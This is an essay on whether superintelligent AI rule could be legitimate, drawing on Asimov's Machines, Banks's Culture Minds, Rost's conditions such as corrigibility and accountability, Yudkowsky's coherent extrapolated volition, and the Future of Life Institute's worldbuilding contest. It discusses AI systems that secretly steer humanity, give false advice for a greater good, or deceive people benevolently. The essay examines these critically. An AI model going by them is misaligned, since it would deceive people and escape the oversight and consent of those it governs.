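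Byerley, the first leader of the world, is probably a robot too. When he first ran for mayor, an opponent accused him of being one, and everybody knew that a robot can't hit a human being. Byerley punched a heckler in front of the cameras and won the election. Calvin later suggested to him that the heckler could have been another robot. Byerley had his body atomised when he died, so nobody will know. If her suspicion is correct, he began his political career by deceiving voters who were worried that he was a robot. Calvin doesn't mind. She says he was a very good mayor and asks what difference it would make if he were a robot.

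### Minds, votes and manners

Banks set a series of novels in the Culture, a civilisation of about thirty trillion people scattered across the galaxy. He says more than Asimov about how his imagined society began. Some nine thousand years before the stories, ships and space habitats broke away from the states and companies that owned them and formed a loose alliance to help one another stay independent. He argues that rebellion is easier in space than on a planet, where a state can surround the rebels. A space habitat can feed itself and move away, and blowing it up destroys whatever the state hoped to keep. The authorities also have to stop every attempt, because the rebels need to succeed only once.

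This argument depends on who controls the machines aboard. A government with an obedient AI on every habitat could stop a rebellion without destroying anything. Banks assumes the AIs of the time cooperated with the rebels, and he thinks real AIs might well agree to help the civilisation that made them.

The most powerful of the Culture's AIs are the Minds. Each starship is run by a Mind, as is many an Orbital, a ring-shaped artificial world that can hold perhaps fifty billion people. An Orbital's Mind manages transport, manufacturing and communications from a Hub at the ring's centre. Ships don't need a human crew, and Banks gives the people aboard a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The critic Alan Jacobs writes in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, that the Minds govern the worlds where the Culture's people live.

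Banks describes the Culture's politics as government by referendum. Anyone can propose a vote on anything at any time, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. If an issue concerns only part of a habitat, everyone who can reasonably claim that it affects them may vote. A Hub or another supervising machine then usually carries out the decision. A few humans, mostly serving in rotation, act as go-betweens, and people who want power are the last to get it. Democracy is weaker on ships, though even the most arrogant Mind will "at least pretend to listen" to its guests.

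Banks's Culture has manners instead of laws. Someone who behaves badly stops getting invitations to parties and finds sarcastic articles about himself on the network. A murderer is offered treatment and followed for life by a "slap-drone", a robot that makes sure he never kills again. Theft is rare because nobody is short of anything. Would-be emperors can rule inside elaborate games. AIs design new AIs to want to live and to enjoy thinking. A new AI that turns out badly can choose between redesign, a smaller role and restricted exile.

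How much the votes matter depends on the Hubs' honesty. On a typical Orbital, the Hub supplies people with information, carries their communications, and supervises the decision after the vote. A Hub that wanted a particular result could choose which facts people saw, and the people best placed to notice would be relying on the Hub for help. Banks never suggests that Hubs do this. Citizens depend for protection on the Minds' character and on other Minds that might object.

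### A vote for war and a war without a vote

The Culture's biggest decision was to fight the Idirans, a religious empire expanding through the galaxy. According to The Culture Wiki, which draws on the appendices to Banks's novel *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the Culture voted directly on the war, fought for 48 years and won completely. It went to war over principle, because the Idirans' advance would have stopped it from improving life in less advanced societies and taken away much of its sense of purpose.

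Ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority refused, declared itself neutral and split off as the Peace faction, and nobody forced it back in. Banks writes that the two sides never completely reunited, and that the faction still has millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals and whole star systems. Many of its members won't rejoin until the majority gives up the future use of force.

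In *Consider Phlebas*, Horza, who works for the Idirans, can't believe that the Culture's ordinary people wanted the war, "no matter how they had voted" (quoted in SuperSummary's guide to the novel). He suspects the war was the Minds' idea. Horza hates the Culture, so his opinion is poor evidence, but a citizen who wanted to prove him wrong would have had to rely on information from the Minds.

Individuals can also leave the Culture, though they lose its technology. If they move to a less advanced society, Contact, the section of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, watches them arrive to make sure they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals. It may also step in later. Contact's secret service is called Special Circumstances. Banks says the Culture's people, who have no serious problems of their own, would find life a little empty without Contact's good works.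 The interventions therefore meet a need of the Culture, and perhaps also of the societies concerned.

The novel *Look to Windward* (2000) is about an intervention in which Special Circumstances secretly tried to overthrow the caste system of a people called the Chelgrians and set off a civil war that killed billions, according to Publishers Weekly's review. Banks said on his official website that the Culture's agents had been trying to get their result with as little effort as possible. He didn't accept their excuse that they weren't used to dealing with a species descended from predators: "They got it wrong and the Culture knows it's got it wrong."

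Strange Horizons concludes that good intentions can't guarantee good results, even with the Minds' intelligence behind them. The Chelgrians also had no say in the plan to remake their society, which depended on their not knowing about it. Inside a Culture habitat, anyone with a reasonable claim to be affected by a decision can vote on it, and the Chelgrians would have qualified under that rule. Banks is more cautious about letting outsiders join the Culture, which doesn't encourage it because it looks too much like colonialism in disguise.

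### Hidden steering and open dependence

The six questions put to the Security Council get very different answers in the two worlds.

| Question | The Federation and its Machines | The Culture |
|---|---|---|
| Who founded it? | The four Regions, in 2044, when the Machines were already running the economy | Breakaway ships and habitats, about nine thousand years before the stories |
| What rules bind it? | A Congress and written rights limit officials; the First Law, as the Machines interpret it, limits the Machines | Manners, and the broad limits within which AIs design new AIs |
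| Who agreed to it? | Voters chose Byerley as mayor; nobody voted for secret steering | The founders joined by choice, and citizens can vote on any issue; outsiders have no vote |
| Who controls force? | No army appears in the story; the Machines control everyone's livelihood | Minds, through their ships, and the drones that restrain violent people |
| Who can remove it? | Nobody, if the Machines can see the attempt coming | Nobody holds an office; citizens can outvote a Hub, which then carries out their decision, or move away |
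| What happens to those who refuse? | They lose their influence and never learn why | Citizens can break away or leave; other societies can't opt out of Contact's attention |

The Federation has formal safeguards, including elections, terms of office, a Congress and a right to privacy that Byerley uses against his accusers. None of them can constrain the Machines, because the Machines hold no office and nobody knows there is a decision to challenge. The Culture has almost no institutions, but its people can disagree openly, and when enough of them disagreed over the war, they left and took their Orbitals with them.

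That freedom depends on the size of space. The Peace faction could leave without taking anything the majority needed, and anyone who disliked their Orbital's Hub could always move to another Orbital. The Culture's best answer to the sixth question therefore isn't available to a government that covers a single planet.

The Culture is also not a singleton. It shares the galaxy with dozens of other major civilisations, and the Idirans were able to fight it for decades. But to the Chelgrians it was an outside power that they could not vote out or exclude, however well it treated its own citizens.

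### Whether a better ruler needs consent

Calvin's question about Byerley applies to both worlds. If a ruler is much wiser than you and wishes you well, you might seem to lose nothing by obeying it, even if no one asked for your consent.

Joseph Raz worked out the most careful version of this thought. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could be justified in submitting their will to someone else's, and answers that an authority is there to serve the people it directs. *The Service Conception* sets out two of his conditions. The "normal justification thesis" requires that people do better by obeying than they would otherwise, as a ship's captain does when a harbour pilot guides him past sandbanks. The "independence condition" requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for yourself. You might let a pharmacist settle your dose of medicine but not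 your choice of husband, even if she would choose well.

The Machines easily meet both conditions when they decide how much steel to make. They do worse if they decide whether humanity becomes pastoral or divides into castes, as Calvin expects them to, because deciding this for ourselves seems to be a large part of what matters. They also do worse with Villafranca, who had every reason to build a sound canal. If his story is true, he followed the Machine's answer and got a cave-in, so he would have done better to ignore it. A defender could reply that he also had a reason to protect humanity by losing his job, but then any ruler could justify giving false advice by pointing to a large enough good.

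Critics object that Raz's account justifies too much. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, argues that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. *The Limits of Razian Authority* reports his related complaint that the thesis gives no grounds for denying legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator, because it puts no limit on how an authority reaches its decisions. The essay considers this objection stronger than the claim that Raz also puts no limit on what an authority may decide, since he does limit that. A superintelligent ruler would be the clearest example of such a dictator.

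David Estlund argues that knowing best doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule, and he calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to think otherwise. Tony Rost, who directs an institute on governing superintelligence, summarises the point in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (2026). An accountant at the next table who sees that you are about to make a terrible investment can warn you, but her expertise doesn't entitle her to move your money.

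Competence does sometimes seem to give someone a claim to obedience. If a nurse passing a car crash tells you to press on a wound, you should do it without demanding her credentials or a vote. But she is in charge for one purpose and only until the ambulance comes, and everyone can see roughly whether she is helping. The Machines' authority has no end and no particular purpose, and the people under it don't know they are obeying.

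The older argument against rule by the wise was that nobody is wise or good enough. Rost attributes a version of it to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought that no guardians could in practice have the knowledge and virtue required. A superintelligence might have the required knowledge. If so, only objections like Estlund's remain, since they would apply even to a ruler who was always right.

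Philip Pettit's objection would hold even against a ruler who was always kind. A slave whose master never beats him and lets him do as he pleases is still dominated in Pettit's sense. He keeps his comforts only as long as the master feels generous, and he will probably take care to keep the master in a good mood. Rost concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate its citizens unless they could effectively challenge and control what it did.

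Asimov's Machines are perhaps not masters in Pettit's sense. A human master is dangerous because he can change his mind, but the First Law prevents a Machine from harming anyone, so it may be unable to interfere at will. However, the Machines decided for themselves that the Law protects humanity first and each person second, and they used this reading to ruin Vrasayana's business. The Law restrains them less because they decide what it means. Calvin's argument that the Machines must keep people happy by keeping them ignorant also comes close to the paternal government that Kant called the greatest despotism thinkable.

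The Culture does better by Pettit's standard, because a citizen who distrusts one Hub can move to another. But if the Minds agreed to ignore the voters, the voters couldn't stop them. Readers know that the Minds mean well because Banks wrote them that way. People living under real machines would have to find out whether the machines meant well, and would need to be able to act if they didn't.

### Six conditions for a superintelligent authority

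Rost's April 2026 paper examines a more modest arrangement than either story does. An AI far more capable than any human institution has one limited job, such as checking that states keep a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers. Humans can suspend or end the AI's role and must renew it at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so the test is about governing rather than whether the machine has gone wrong.

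He draws six conditions from political theory and AI safety research, and treats failure on any one of them as enough to reject a proposal:

- Legitimacy: the authority can justify its right to rule, and not merely its skill.
- Accountability: people can see what it does, make it answer for its decisions and impose penalties.
- Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down, in practice as well as in law.
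- Non-domination: the governed can effectively contest what it does.
- Subsidiarity: it handles only what lower levels of government can't handle for themselves.
- Resilience: its failure wouldn't bring down everything else.

Rost first tests real institutions against the conditions, and none passes perfectly. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, although its maker kept its workings secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and didn't let it determine sentences. Central banks do well on accountability because legislators can question their governors, see whether inflation is on target and replace the leadership. Rome gave its dictators six months at most, and Cincinnatus resigned within sixteen days. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a draft European law on collective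 action, and the European Commission withdrew it, though it denied that their objection was the reason. In each case, according to Rost, somebody outside the institution could understand enough of its actions to judge it.

A superintelligent authority removes that protection. Rost finds that it would fail four of the six conditions because of the gap in ability, however well people designed it. He thinks better institutions might fix two of these. Several AIs that checked one another could make the system more resilient, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the AI's job. But those limits would be under constant pressure. Legislatures that saw the AI do well would give it more work, an emergency would give it a reason to exceed its limits and people a reason to approve afterwards, and complex problems usually involve more than one department.

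The Machines' rise looks much like the first of these pressures. An administrator of the Tropics calls his Machine a labour-saving device that his people could do without. He says they feed it data and follow its instructions. Nobody had to give it the power to command. Asimov's four Machines also show that having several AIs isn't enough, since each relied on the others' results and they couldn't serve as independent checks.

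Rost thinks that better design would not be enough to secure legitimacy and non-domination, and that philosophers would need new theories. Rawls's standard of legitimacy requires reasons that citizens can assess, which they can't do if they can't follow the AI's reasoning. They also can't contest a decision effectively if the AI understands the dispute, and them, far better than they understand it. Accountability has the same weakness, although Rost groups it with corrigibility as a problem that technical progress might solve. A secretive central bank can still answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders, but all these checks weaken when overseers can't follow what they are overseeing.

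Raz's account seems to avoid this problem because it requires only that people do better by following an authority, not that they understand it. Rost considers it the most promising route. But somebody still has to judge whether people do better. A superintelligence would change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it, and it could influence the statistics by which people judged it. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those statistics measured anything worth having.

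Rost raises an obvious objection to his own method. He took his conditions from theories that assume citizens can understand and challenge their rulers, then applied them to a ruler he defined as beyond their understanding. He replies that the conditions gave varied results for existing institutions, and that the failure is informative because it exposes an assumption political theorists had never needed to state. The second reply is better, because a test can distinguish central banks from sentencing software and still have only one possible result for a superintelligence.

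Much therefore depends on whether people could follow the reasoning of a far more capable AI. Rost separates reasoning that people can't see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. He expects the second kind from a superintelligence, since its advantage comes from thinking in ways humans can't. But a proof that took centuries to find can sometimes be checked in an afternoon. If many government decisions are like that, an AI could reach them by methods no human could have used and still give reasons that people could examine. Rost accepts that if the difficulty turned out to be only that people can't see the reasoning, legitimacy would become an engineering problem.

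The problem of domination would remain, as Asimov's ending shows. Calvin works out the Machines' reasons for the errors in an evening and explains them to Byerley in a few minutes, but neither of them can do anything about it.

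## Coherent extrapolated volition and the consent people would give

Asimov's Machines decide for themselves what is good for humanity, but a superintelligence could instead take its aims from the people it rules. The best-known plan for this is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under CEV, a superintelligence would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hoped to build such an AI.

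Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would have a world authority follow the wishes that the people under it would have if they were wiser. These wiser people don't exist, and it is doubtful whether their agreement can substitute for the consent of the people who do.

### What Fred would want

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky says that his "volition" is box B, because he would ask for that one if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out, from knowledge of his mind, what he would choose after changes such as learning the facts.

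Knowing more is the simplest change. Thinking faster covers whatever Fred would realise if he had another week to think about the problem. Becoming more the person he wishes he were is harder to picture, so Yudkowsky supposes that Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says he is protecting other people, but an AI that could read his mind would find that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The last change, growing up further together, requires the AI to predict how people would influence one another, since nobody develops in isolation.

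Each change takes the predicted Fred further from the real one. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance" and measures it by how hard it would be to explain the result to the real Fred. At a short distance Fred would readily agree with the result, at a medium distance he would need a long education before he agreed, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thinks human friends should extrapolate a person's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. But he also thinks that if Fred tells a genie to stop arguing and it then grants him a fatal wish, the genie has more or less murdered him. He concludes that something as powerful as a genie needs different precautions.

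### Where wishes agree

The AI would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive and look for agreement among them, which Yudkowsky calls coherence. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%. Blocking an action takes less opposition than approving it takes support, and the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. When wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI must leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

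Yudkowsky expected a fair amount of agreement because many disputes rest on false beliefs or poor reasoning. He also thought that hatreds cancel out, since Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. He accepted that he might be wrong and that humanity might want nothing in particular.

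Others doubt that people share a common wish. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that people have only the detailed morality of their own culture, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) declines to assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Without a common wish, a plan for designing the whole future would fail, but a plan for preventing disasters would be less affected. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips while still disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

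### A first process that can replace itself

Yudkowsky calls the program the builders write the "initial dynamic". It is meant to find out what arrangement people want, which might be a legislature, a constitution, a different superintelligence or no AI at all. If people would not want an AI to carry out their extrapolated wishes, the program replaces itself or shuts down. Yudkowsky also expected direct voting to take over once people were wise enough to vote for what they would want on reflection.

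He changed his mind about part of this within two days of writing it, and announced in the essay itself that it was "already obsolete". He had noticed that he was confusing a procedure for choosing a world with a description of a pleasant world to live in. The rules about how much agreement the AI needs belonged mostly to the description. If the first program insisted on compromise, people could hardly remove that rule, because they would have to compromise about removing it. He now thought that a strong enough majority should perhaps be able to rewrite the program entirely. Some readers have mistakenly concluded from this change that he abandoned CEV.

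Coherent extrapolated volition protects minorities only temporarily. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of extrapolated humanity formed one bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and he calls this "a real possibility". He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the program because, he says, if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He guesses, though, that the program's successor will contain such a list.

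Yudkowsky's main safeguard is a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome before the launch and answers only yes or no. Arbital suggests that the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else. The job would be very hard, because a good judge would have to approve of a future that shocked her and still recognise a real disaster. Yudkowsky points out that the America of 2000 would have horrified the America of 1800, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He wasn't sure whether the plan would need a judge.

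### Three groups and a cure for ageing

Suppose humanity consists of three groups and a superintelligence could cure ageing. The first group, 45% of people, wants everyone to have the cure. The second, 35%, wants nobody to have it because it expects overcrowding and dictators who never die. The third, 20%, believes that God sets the length of a life and wants to ban the cure as a sin. If everyone voted today, the cure would lose by 55 to 45.

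Their extrapolated wishes might converge. Perhaps the second group is wrong about the facts, because there is room for everyone and constitutions can limit how long anybody rules. Perhaps believers who had grown up further alongside the others would still refuse the cure themselves, but would no longer want to stop anyone else from taking it. The first group, after longer thought, might not want to press it on anyone. The AI would then offer the cure to whoever wanted it, even though most people alive would have voted against this, and it wouldn't have to persuade them first.

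Alternatively, the second group might still object after reflection. Its members might learn that there is plenty of room and still think a world is worse if the old never make way for the young. Under the original rules, strong and settled opposition from a third of humanity would probably stop the AI from spreading the cure. The AI could still prevent plagues, which all three groups want. But it would leave ageing alone, as the second group asked, and members of the first group would go on dying of old age. However, the other 65% might agree to replace the rule that protects the second group.

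The third group might reject extrapolation itself. Its members could say that a person who had read everything and lost their faith would no longer be them, so the AI should go by what they say now. Yudkowsky's definition partly allows for this, because the AI is supposed to extrapolate people as they wish to be extrapolated. He doesn't make clear whether the believers as they are now, or improved versions of them, would choose how that is done. Even if the AI left their faith untouched, their refusal would be one input to a decision about everybody. Yudkowsky says the project should shut down if humans turn out not to want a soulless machine to predict them, but the refusal of a fifth of humanity would probably not be enough to stop it.

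Christian Rovner, a correspondent, put a similar case to Yudkowsky. Rovner wanted a minority's idea of its rights to protect that minority without binding everyone. Yudkowsky replied that he preferred to start with a collective process because it could later decide to set individuals free, whereas a process that started with separate individuals could never become collective. The believers therefore get an exit right only if extrapolated humanity grants them one.

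### Later caveats

Arbital presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, but only for builders who are extremely confident that they can make it pursue a complicated goal. It advises against CEV for a first AI, because even "know more" is hard to define and an AI with such an open-ended mission is harder to make safe than one that carries out limited tasks. It recommends that the builders first use a limited AI to remove the immediate danger, and agree beforehand that CEV comes next.

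Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that if the first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, its values will shape everyone's future, and that its builders may not know what people truly want or what is good for them. He therefore considers "indirect normativity", which means giving the AI a way to work out the right values rather than a list of them. CEV is one version, and another is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right, with CEV as a fallback. The second is even further from consent, because what is morally right need not depend on what anybody wants.

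Bostrom had also suggested a parliament for settling conflicts between ethical theories, in which each theory gets a limited amount of influence to use on the questions most important under that theory. Arbital applies this idea to CEV, so that a few people who care deeply about animals could protect them from a majority that hardly cares. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning that he credits to Thomas Cederborg. If the bargaining starts from a lottery in which anyone might become dictator, and 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, that 1% could demand nearly everything in exchange for not doing it. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the lottery, and said that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt anyway.

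### Why a hypothetical contract is no contract

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that CEV has anyone's consent. He writes that it would have no moral authority and that he would not be obliged to agree with it. But a defender of a CEV-guided world government could easily appeal to hypothetical consent, as Rawls did for his principles of justice. Rawls asked what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know nothing about their own characteristics and circumstances (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). Yudkowsky's choosers, by contrast, know far more about themselves than real people do.

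The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose you are playing poker and a card turns out to be missing in the middle of a hand. The other player wants to throw the hand in, and says you would have agreed to that if anyone had raised it before the game. You may well have, but the good argument for throwing the hand in is that it is fair, and an agreement you never made adds nothing to that. In the same way, if it is fair to offer the ageing cure to whoever wants it, fairness is the reason to offer it. The AI's prediction that the second group would eventually agree does not add to that reason the way a vote would have.

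Dworkin also gives the example of a painting that you would have sold for $100 on Monday, before you found out that it was valuable. No court should make you sell it at that price on Wednesday. CEV avoids this problem because it appeals to what you would choose with better information. But you might instead refuse $100 because you think the painting is a Rembrandt, while a dealer knows that it is a copy worth $20 and that you would sell if you knew. She still can't take the painting and leave the money, and ought to tell you what she knows and ask again.

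Dworkin allows one case where hypothetical consent counts. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would agree. The man loses nothing by not being asked, since he would have said yes there and then. The part of CEV that Yudkowsky calls "emergency first aid" resembles this case. If an AI had an hour to stop something that was about to kill everyone, it could safely assume that people wanted it to. The ageing cure is different because the patients are conscious and most of them have said no.

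Clayton (2015), in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*, points out that Dworkin used hypothetical choices in his own theory of justice. Such choices may therefore help identify fair terms even if they can't bind anyone to those terms. Cynthia Stark's view, that hypothetical consent can make a government legitimate without obliging people to obey it, is more favorable to CEV. But philosophers argue about hypothetical consent in public, where anyone can dispute their reasoning. With CEV, the AI proposing to act would also be the only one able to determine what people would agree to.

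Philosophers who judge legitimacy by procedure also object that people never actually have the arguments with one another that CEV predicts. For Habermas, as *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains, legitimate law must come out of communication among free and equal citizens. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) holds that even an AI that could predict everyone's reactions would need open procedures, where the people affected can contribute what they know, contest decisions and demand reasons. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted an AI that would "shut up and help". He guessed that an AI that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would hurt them by discouraging them from working out their own philosophies.

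The paper *Position* (2026) notes that an AI following CEV would deceive people if idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception. It proposes fixed requirements, such as honesty and lawfulness, that no extrapolated wish could override. These would help people check what the AI was doing, but somebody would have to choose them, and Yudkowsky left out a bill of rights because he didn't trust himself or any other programmer to choose one.

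### A fair way not to choose

Yudkowsky defends CEV as fair, because whoever builds the first superintelligence has no better right than anyone else to decide humanity's future. He calls it "just my attempt not to be a jerk". *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives a small example of what he wanted to avoid. If an AI assistant won't let you buy meat because its makers' standards forbid it, it subjects you to values you don't share. A superintelligence could impose its makers' values on everyone, in every part of life.

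Yudkowsky tests the idea by imagining that al-Qaeda is building a superintelligence and is afraid of getting it wrong. The programmers ask themselves what they would advise an atheistic American Jew in the same position. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't listen. The best general advice they can offer is to distrust his present opinions, extrapolate what he would want if he were wiser, and include the whole world in the extrapolation. Then they realise they should take this advice too. *A theory of appropriateness* describes the two sides as discovering they share a single extrapolated volition. But in Yudkowsky's version they agree only on the question, and the terrorists still expect the answer to be Islam.

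Arbital compares people who disagree about values but accept CEV to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but accept the same experiment. This is an advantage over a plan that writes one side's values into the machine, because rivals who would fight over the content of the program might agree on a method, at least until they saw the result. But the scientists actually agree to the experiment. If the world's peoples voted to adopt CEV, they too would have actually consented to the method, and Dworkin's objection to hypothetical consent would lose much of its force. If a team adopted CEV for them, it would have treated people fairly in one respect without having asked them.

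### Who counts, who launches it and who may stop it

The builders can't leave it to the AI to decide whose wishes to extrapolate, because it needs that list before it can begin. Näsström raised the same problem about founding a state, where somebody must decide who the people are before the people can decide anything.

Arbital proposes to count every living human, including infants and tribes that have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals partly because their extrapolated wishes might be horrifying, and because people who care about them can speak for them. It also leaves out the dead. One reason is political, since living people can withdraw their support from the project but the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". The dead could be added later if most extrapolated people thought it fair. Uncontacted tribes can't withdraw support either, but Arbital includes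 them because ignoring powerless living people would be a nasty thing to do.

A commenter on the page replies that other people would allocate votes differently. Rich people might want votes in proportion to their present influence, and parents of large families might want votes for future generations. The commenter adds that if the aim is to prevent a fight, the builders should give each person enough influence to keep them from starting one, which would favour researchers, investors and regulators over everyone else.

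Arbital gives the project's contributors a special role in case most people turn out to be "selfish bastards" who would happily keep artificial minds as slaves. The AI would also extrapolate the contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and let them accept or reject everyone else's result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without those parts of people that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. If they rejected that as well, the AI would shut down. The contributors could therefore block a decision but not dictate one, like the permanent members of the Security Council. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2004 principle that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

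The builders would also launch CEV. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that different definitions of volition might lead to different final arrangements, each best by its own standard. This didn't bother him much, as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. He would let the programmers try up to three definitions if the first result seemed terrible. In Arbital's plan, an earlier AI has already done something drastic enough to remove the immediate danger, so its owners may hold a decisive advantage before CEV begins. They would found whatever singleton followed, and extrapolated humanity could replace their program only through that program.

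Before the final launch, the programmers can stop the project, and so can a Last Judge if they appoint one. Yudkowsky lets the programmers abandon a running CEV but forbids them to adjust it to get results they prefer: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." After the final launch, no one has a special role. In June 2004 Yudkowsky explained on a mailing list that the collective volition itself makes the decisions about the AI's code, rather than being something outside the AI that it tries to satisfy. On that view, humanity would be governing itself and could stop whenever it truly wanted to.

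But the people alive might want to stop when their extrapolated selves didn't. Yudkowsky writes in the essay, "If we scream, the rules change," but he also says that what you want now, though it counts for something, may be overridden if your future self would be horrified by it. Whether people's objections prevailed could therefore depend on whether the AI predicted that they would still object later.

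### The missing paragraph

Voters would need to understand CEV before voting to adopt it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues against replacing elections with a sophisticated AI, partly on the grounds that legitimacy depends on informed consent and that nobody can commit to something they don't understand.

In 2026, supporters of CEV discussed this difficulty in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of AI 2040, its scenario for delaying superintelligence. One was dismayed that people so rarely mentioned CEV any more. Another was planning a post with the same complaint, but had left CEV out of this discussion because they thought a plan like AI 2040's should fit into a paragraph that a fairly smart person would read and find fair. This supporter wrote that it would be great to have such a paragraph for CEV, but that they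 didn't currently have one.

Someone suggested in one sentence that you would get a warning whenever you were certain to wish later that you'd had one. The supporter called this a good start but pointed out that CEV would also reshape the world according to what you would later wish. Most people would probably accept the warning more readily, since they could ignore it.

The supporter then described a common objection, which is that people's future selves might want strange things. Supporters answer that the AI would act only on wishes that appeared in many simulated futures. People reply that someone who has thought for a thousand years may still be alien to them, and that they never agreed to identify with that person. Because of this objection, the supporter preferred a version in which the AI asks what a person's future self would do if specifically trying to help that person as they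 are now, and acts only where the answers agree across time and simulations. The supporter added that they might easily change their mind about this.

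## The Future of Life Institute's 2045 worldbuilding contest

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks and benefits of powerful technologies, ran a contest for plausible and hopeful accounts of life with AGI in 2045. Unlike Yudkowsky, who left the politics of the future for a superintelligence to work out, the institute fixed the political outcome and asked the public to explain how the world had reached it. It offered about $100,000 in prizes, and 144 teams from 44 countries entered, according to its *Worldbuilding competition*.

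### What the rules settled in advance

Worldbuilding means inventing a fictional world in detail, as novelists and film-makers do for their stories. Each team wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one figure (such as a rise in GDP) for every year. Each team also wrote two short stories about a day in someone's life in 2045, answered a list of questions, and made a picture, video or piece of music. The first prize was $20,000 and the two second prizes were $10,000 each, with more money for larger teams.

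The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, set ground rules for every team's world. In that world, AGI has existed for at least five years and AI is transforming the world sector by sector. The United States, the EU and China have kept a "steady, if uneasy, power equilibrium", while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the world is not dystopian.

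Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers, explained the contest's political rule in *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). The world of 2045 would have no "one world government" and would not have splintered into countless small powers. He could imagine both, but he wanted to keep most of the world roughly as it was and concentrate on what AI changed. He admitted that this was hard to reconcile with how much AGI would change, and he left entrants to work out how people had kept control of AGI and which institutions they had needed.

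Entrants could therefore invent any route, but they couldn't conclude that no route existed or that the most likely one ended in one country's victory. One reader of the announcement expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI and thought that no story could both follow the rules and be plausible. Another found it strange to have to assume that AGI would cause no surprising upset in power. One of the people responsible for the rules replied that they were varying one thing at a time and didn't mean that this future was the most probable. The institute also added a note saying that the rules were meant to make entrants concentrate on how to avoid power upsets, wars and catastrophes.

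Teams had to answer questions about how AGI had stayed safe, how the world had avoided arms races, who held power in the United States, the EU and China, and how equally wealth was spread. They also had to give the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, and say which human rights two countries respected better or worse than in 2022. But no question covered who had agreed to any new global arrangements, or what happened to a country that refused them. Teams could raise these matters under human rights or national decision-making, or complete the form without mentioning them.

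### One AI for every government

"Core Central" came closest to the world government that Aguirre had ruled out, and won one of the second prizes. Its makers were seven researchers from two Cambridge institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

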